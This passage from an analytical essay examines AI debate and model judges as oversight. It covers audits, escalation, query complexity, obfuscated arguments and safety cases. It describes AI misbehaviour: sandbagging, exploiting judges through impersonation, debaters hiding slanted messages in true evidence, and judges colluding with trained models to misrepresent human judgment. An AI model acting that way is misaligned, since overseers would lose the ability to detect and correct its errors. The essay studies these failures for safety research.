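The comparison with a model judge is imperfect because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a good judge would be wrong less often. The experiment also did not ask people to review a judge's verdict. It still suggests that a judge's short summary is a poor basis for correction, and that a reviewer with time for only one document should read the debate. She could then form her own opinion before seeing the verdict, which would make it easier to notice a disagreement.

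### Known answers to questions people cannot solve

Validation can also cover questions people couldn't work out themselves, because they can know the answers in other ways. They can plant an error in a correct solution, run a program against hidden tests, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Similarly, in the experiments on hidden stories, the researchers withheld the text from the judge and kept the answer key.

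Hall and Thompson's tests of AI auditors relied partly on planted cases. They gave five models a set of transcripts from METR, some of them labelled by human reviewers, and asked the models to find misbehaviour, including sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities. Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its recorded reasoning. They therefore knew which transcripts contained sabotage, whether or not they could have spotted it by reading.

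The strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent transcripts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with those rates would find 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms. A person who relied entirely on the auditor would be wrong about 86 per cent of the flagged transcripts and would miss the other 20 cases of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every instance.

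Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, as assigned wrong answers were in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. A judge that passes a test with planted errors might therefore catch a smaller share of errors in actual use.

The size of the test limits what it can show as well. A judge with a true error rate of *e* gets through *n* independent questions without a mistake with probability

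(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A judge with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 300 questions correctly, so a perfect score cannot confidently rule out that error rate. Even then, the result applies to later questions only if they resemble the test. It doesn't show how the judge would perform against debaters who have since learned to exploit it, or on a policy question whose right answer depends on values.

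This premise should therefore be narrower. Validation covers questions whose answers people can find out, and its relevance to other questions is an assumption. Developers can test part of that assumption by validating a judge on easy questions and then checking it on harder ones that experts can answer. They cannot test whether the judge is still reliable on questions that no expert can answer.

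### Experts, instruments and a good record

Even if people defer to the model judge, that may not be a problem. Patients defer to surgeons, and hardly anyone checks whether a thermometer is accurate. If this kind of deference is reasonable, a person who trusts a reliable model judge gives up no more than people normally do when they rely on experts and instruments.

The objection is right that no single person needs to be able to correct everything, but trust in surgeons and thermometers usually depends on other people being able to correct their errors. Another surgeon can review the operation, and a technician can check the thermometer against a reference instrument. A patient who defers to a surgeon relies on a profession whose other members can detect an error and act on it, so the four conditions can hold for the profession even though they do not hold for the patient.

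A model judge can have the same support on school mathematics or stories with an answer key. When no expert can check the answer, the only available reviewers may be other models. They might still catch errors, especially if their weaknesses differ from the judge's, but their agreement is not human correction, and it is not strong evidence of truth if they learned the same mistake.

A good track record can justify trust where direct inspection is impossible, provided that mistakes come to light. People can trust a weather forecaster without understanding the forecasting model because they can see whether it rained. They eventually learn something from a wrong verdict on a safety question if it leads to an accident, but they may never know about one that leads a model to adopt a slightly worse argument during training. A record that includes only the verdicts people could verify may look excellent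 even if the other verdicts are poor.

Human judges also make mistakes, sometimes more than models do. On the scientific questions that Carro and colleagues used, all five commercial model judges were far more accurate than people after a debate. This is a good reason to use model judges, but it does not show that their verdicts contain human correction. A process can become more accurate and still lose its means of recovering from the errors that remain.

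A person who is no more accurate than the model can still help correct its errors if the two make different mistakes. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o and human judges were each right about 70 per cent of the time and agreed in 67.9 per cent of debates. If those accuracies apply to the same debates, then in every 1,000 the model was wrong in 302, and the person was right in 162 of those. The person was also wrong in 159 debates that the model got right, so always siding with the person would gain almost nothing. But the debates where they disagreed, about a third of the total, contained more than half of the model's errors. Someone would have to review those debates to work out who was right.

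The argument that only trust remains therefore holds just for final verdicts on questions where no person could confirm the answer, even after hearing both debaters, and where no later test or event will reveal a mistake. In other cases, people can correct the verdict, the judge or the training procedure, though they may not do so.

How much that class matters depends partly on how hard it is to align systems far more capable than people, a problem often called superalignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal and now chief scientist at Resolution, debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected superalignment to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled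 strong disagreement.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, treats debate as one of several ingredients for giving a model the right training objective. The others are a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour, a solution to arguments whose flaws are too well hidden to find, and "good human input". On Irving's more hopeful view, a developer who uses a model to judge every debate still has to get good human input from somewhere. If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky expects, bringing back a human judge would probably not solve it.

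## How much human checking can be kept when models give most verdicts

A model judge might give a million verdicts during a training run, when people have time to examine only a few hundred. They could choose those verdicts at random or pick the ones that look doubtful. They could also set up each debate so that a person has to settle only one small point, or test a claim with a series of quick checks. Each method keeps some human correction, but they guard against different errors.

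### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, people pick some of the models' verdicts at random and judge those debates again. They should pick only after the models have given their verdicts, so that no model can behave differently on the cases people will check.

Suppose the auditors check 300 verdicts and find no errors. At 95 per cent confidence, the error rate *e* could still be as high as about 1 per cent, so up to about 10,000 of the million verdicts could be wrong. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of verdicts checked, so the auditors would have to check about 3,000 verdicts and still find no errors to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

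This assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only a share *s* of the errors, a clean audit limits the rate of noticed errors, *s* × *e*, so the limit on the error rate *e* becomes about 3/(300*s*). If auditors notice one error in five, the limit is 5 per cent, or 50,000 wrong verdicts in a million. A developer can estimate *s* by planting errors, but real errors may be harder to notice.

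Random samples also tend to miss rare kinds of question. If one debate in 1,000 concerns a particular type of security flaw, a sample of 300 contains no such debate about 74 per cent of the time. The judge could get every debate of that type wrong and still pass the audit.

A fixed audit loses most of its value once training has changed the debates. Suppose a phrase makes the judge accept any wrong answer, and one solution in 10,000 contains it when the audit is done. A sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including the phrase. If the phrase earns extra reward, training will spread it, and the error rate can rise far above 1 per cent even though the audit was accurate at the time. Impersonation of the judge spread in this way in Google DeepMind's run without a critic.

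The developer therefore has to keep auditing as training goes on. If people check one verdict in every 1,000 and notice one error in five, they will catch about one in every 5,000 wrong verdicts, whatever the judge's error rate. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the other 4,999 can do before someone acts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, similarly call a setting *low-stakes* if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the delay before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Thousands of slightly wrong rewards might meet that definition, but thousands of dangerous software updates would not.

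### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

In a random audit, people spend most of their time checking correct verdicts. *Escalation* is meant to use that time better by sending people only the verdicts most likely to be wrong, such as those where the judge reports low confidence, two judges disagree, or a critic objects. The remaining verdicts stand without review.

Michael and colleagues argued that debate could be useful even if it left some questions unsettled, as long as judges were not "exploitably confidently wrong". Escalation depends on the same condition. In an invented example where the condition fails, two model judges are each wrong in 10 per cent of a million debates with two possible answers, and people review every debate on which the judges disagree.

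| Overlap between the judges' errors | Verdicts sent to people | Wrong verdicts that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 180,000 | 10,000 |
| Half of each judge's errors | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| All errors | 0 | 100,000 |

The more errors the judges share, the fewer cases reach people. A developer who watched only the reviewers' workload might take the drop as a sign that the judges were improving. Judges are likely to share some errors, because many models have the same biases when judging, such as a preference for longer answers.

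Training can make confident errors more common. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the proposer's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, so a wrong answer that won all eight votes received twice the reward of one that won four. If people reviewed only split votes, they would miss the wrong answers that training rewarded most. Confidence can also mislead without any training. Copies of Claude with an assigned false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

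Critics' objections are a poor guide to which verdicts need human checking if critics can object without penalty. The unrestrained critic in the concurrent Qwen experiment learned to object to every solution, so if objections had triggered human review, it would have sent every solution to a person. At five minutes each, even the 180,000 disputed verdicts in the first row of the table would take 15,000 hours to check.

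Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ran simulations relevant to whether an undisputed answer can be trusted. One model answered very hard exam questions, and a second could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. Answers the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. However, the second model rejected most of the wrong answers that the first was told to defend.

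A random audit of the verdicts that nobody escalated can reveal some of the shared errors. In the middle row of the table, 50,000 of the 900,000 unreviewed verdicts are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about 17 of them, and auditors who notice one error in five would find about three. Those three would be enough to show that agreement between the judges is unreliable, but the other errors would remain unfound.

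### Asking a person to settle one small point

The outcome of a long debate may depend on a detail that anyone can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the program.

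In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge needs to read. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of *n* bits. Two debaters write a transcript of any length, and the judge then reads single bits of the transcript or the input, choosing each one based on those already read. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for an honest debater to always be able to secure the right verdict, whatever the opponent does.

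Their main practical bound is

debate query complexity ≤ log₂ *s* + 3,

where *s* is the number of gates in a circuit that computes the answer, and each gate performs one logical operation on two bits. The proof has one debater, Alice, write down the output of every gate. Her opponent, Bob, names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits for its two inputs and its claimed output. For a circuit of about a million gates, 23 bits are enough.

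Reading so little of the transcript does not narrow the range of problems that debate can decide. The problems that need only on the order of log *n* bits are those in PSPACE/poly, essentially the large class that the 2018 analogy assigned to debate. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity, but that figure is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. If the circuit has *n*³ gates, their bound gives 63 queries, which is still very small.

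If these results applied to real debates, developers would have less reason to replace human judges to save time. But the results count bits rather than human judgments. Most of the 23 bits only locate the disputed gate, and the verifier then compares three bits with a table of the gate's possible outputs. No such table exists for a debate about immigration policy, where the last point in dispute might be whether a certain hardship is acceptable. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would affect the number of queries.

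Irving and colleagues raised a related doubt in 2018. A judge who doesn't understand the concepts involved can still check that a debater has followed a mechanical procedure, but people often reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise. Irving and colleagues also noted that narrowing a debate to one consideration works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but may not work otherwise.

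The theory also requires a verifier that never misreads a bit, and debaters that know how it reaches its verdict. A model judge meets neither requirement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list opaque verifiers among their open problems. Their debaters also have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. Without that power, he may know an error exists but be unable to locate it.

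### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. He will probably choose an interval with no factor in it, in which case Alice wins. The judge answers the final small question correctly but still reaches the wrong verdict.

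This is an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains a flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Beth Barnes also reported the problem in 2020, from experiments in which people debated mainly counterintuitive physics questions. The doubly-efficient debate of 2023 avoids it by making the debaters write out a complete argument that people could check, but such an argument may be far too long to produce.

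Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) move the task of finding an error from Bob to Alice. In *prover–estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then disputes one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a human judgment settles the last one. Alice's reward in each round depends on the size of the error she has found.

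Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true but says they cannot all be true. Whichever claim Alice disputes is probably true, so his estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing because she can't find a serious mistake in Bob's estimates.

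An honest Alice can still win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, *ρ* is 1,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

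If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even if they are correct. Rejecting correct arguments is the safer mistake, but it could exclude much of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in a form a computer can check and use the new protocol for less exact evidence.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so training should reward correct answers overall, but the judge may still decide an individual debate wrongly. The amount of computation Bob needs could be another obstacle, because the bound on it grows more than eightfold with each additional claim per round. The theorem has also needed correction, because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error.

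Even with stable arguments, a person who sees only the last small claim may miss a trick spread across several claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument. Each part would look sound, and prover–estimator debate has no rule that punishes the inconsistency.

### Many quick checks of one claim

Another way to save human effort is to test a claim repeatedly, using checks that each have a known chance of exposing a falsehood. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol for a person reviewing a single model's claim, without an opposing debater. The person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries it out. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and the person accepts it when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if time runs out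 first.

If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, it passes ten in a row with probability at most

(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about one in a thousand. The checks need not be strictly independent, but the limit of one half has to hold each time, even after the claim has passed all the earlier checks. Asking the same question ten times would not work, because a false claim that passed once would pass every time.

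Unlike most such theory, the protocol allows for human mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The table applies this to ten checks with *q* = ½, assuming that the model always supplies the details the person needs.

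| Chance that the person performs each check correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.25% | 35% |

Human mistakes weaken the guarantee for true claims much more than the guarantee against false ones, because a single mistake can cause a true claim to be rejected. Adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass, but it also gives true claims more chances to fail.

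The protocol works well when a false claim is likely to fail any given check. Multiplying two large grids of numbers is a good example, because a quick random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3 per cent with five such tests, and at most 6.2 per cent when a person does the whole multiplication. But they had to assume how mentally demanding each task was, and halving the assumed demand of the full multiplication lowered its limit to 3.4 per cent.

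Other claims can be false in only one small place. In another of the paper's examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser tests the claim by checking requirements at random. If the schedule has 1,000 requirements and violates one, each check misses the conflict 99.9 per cent of the time. The organiser would need almost 3,000 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5 per cent, so going through the whole list once would be better. Repeated checks have the same weakness here as a random audit.

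Nobody knows *q* for most of the work that AI debate is meant to supervise. The protocol also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, which rules out many questions of value. A model judge could perform the checks only if the developer could limit the judge's chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy a debater used.

No people took part in the simulations, so they don't show whether people can perform such checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

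### True evidence that carries a second message

These checks all test whether a claim is true. A debater could pass them and still use true evidence to influence what people believe about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says the bridge is unsafe is right, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but may also form an opinion about who is to blame that neither debater had to defend.

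Holland and colleagues prove that one debate protocol leaves room for this kind of hidden message. Alice reports a probability at each of *T* steps, and Bob may challenge any report that looks wrong. Alice also knows the answer to a yes-or-no question that is not under debate. She moves every report up by a small amount *Δ* if that answer is yes, and down by the same amount if it is no. When *Δ* is small enough, Bob cannot tell it from ordinary sampling error, and Alice wins about as often as she would have with honest reports. Yet the information the judge could extract about the other question grows at least in proportion to

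*Δ*²*T*,

until it approaches a limit.

The allowed changes are tiny. Even in the most permissive version of the protocol, *Δ* must be below about 0.0004, so the formula suggests that a substantial message would take millions of steps, though the theorem leaves the exact factor open. The result also concerns what a judge could learn, not what people would believe, and the message in the proof is true. Researchers would have to test such messages on people to show that they mislead, but Holland and colleagues cite other work from 2026 on language models that manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

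Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single report. If Alice's reports have all leaned the same way over the last *W* steps, he can ask the verifier to check their average. This exposes changes smaller by a factor of √*W*, but the verifier has to examine many more steps. A person who looks at only one step, or at a few separate checks, has little chance of noticing a consistent slant, so reducing how much people have to read makes this kind of influence harder to detect.

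### What a safety case requires of human judgments

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Training rewards come from a model that simulates human judges, so people would not decide every debate. The case nevertheless depends on human judgments, and it needs evidence for two claims about them:

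- People's judgments have a bounded systematic error, measured against the truth.
- The model's simulation of those judgments has a bounded systematic error, measured against what people would decide.

The case limits only systematic mistakes, such as a weakness for emotional arguments, because these keep rewarding the same wrong behaviour. If people were systematically wrong on up to 4 per cent of the relevant questions, and the model departed from their judgments on up to another 3 per cent, up to 7 per cent of its verdicts could be wrong. Using this kind of model as a judge therefore requires a limit on how often it departs from people's judgments, in addition to the existing limit on people's systematic mistakes.

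Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judges in trial debates. In mathematics and similar fields, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though people may do worse on questions without known answers. For those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody yet knows how small the systematic error has to be. Their sketch makes the task easier by excluding questions that involve value judgments, where people's views matter most.

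The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. The sketch suggests showing that the judge is incapable of this deception, but notes that this argument may not work for a sufficiently capable judge.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including this one, for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries and paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch provides for continued training after deployment, but with the same kind of reward as before. If the human judgments behind the reward contain a systematic error, this training will preserve it until people find it and change the reward. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.
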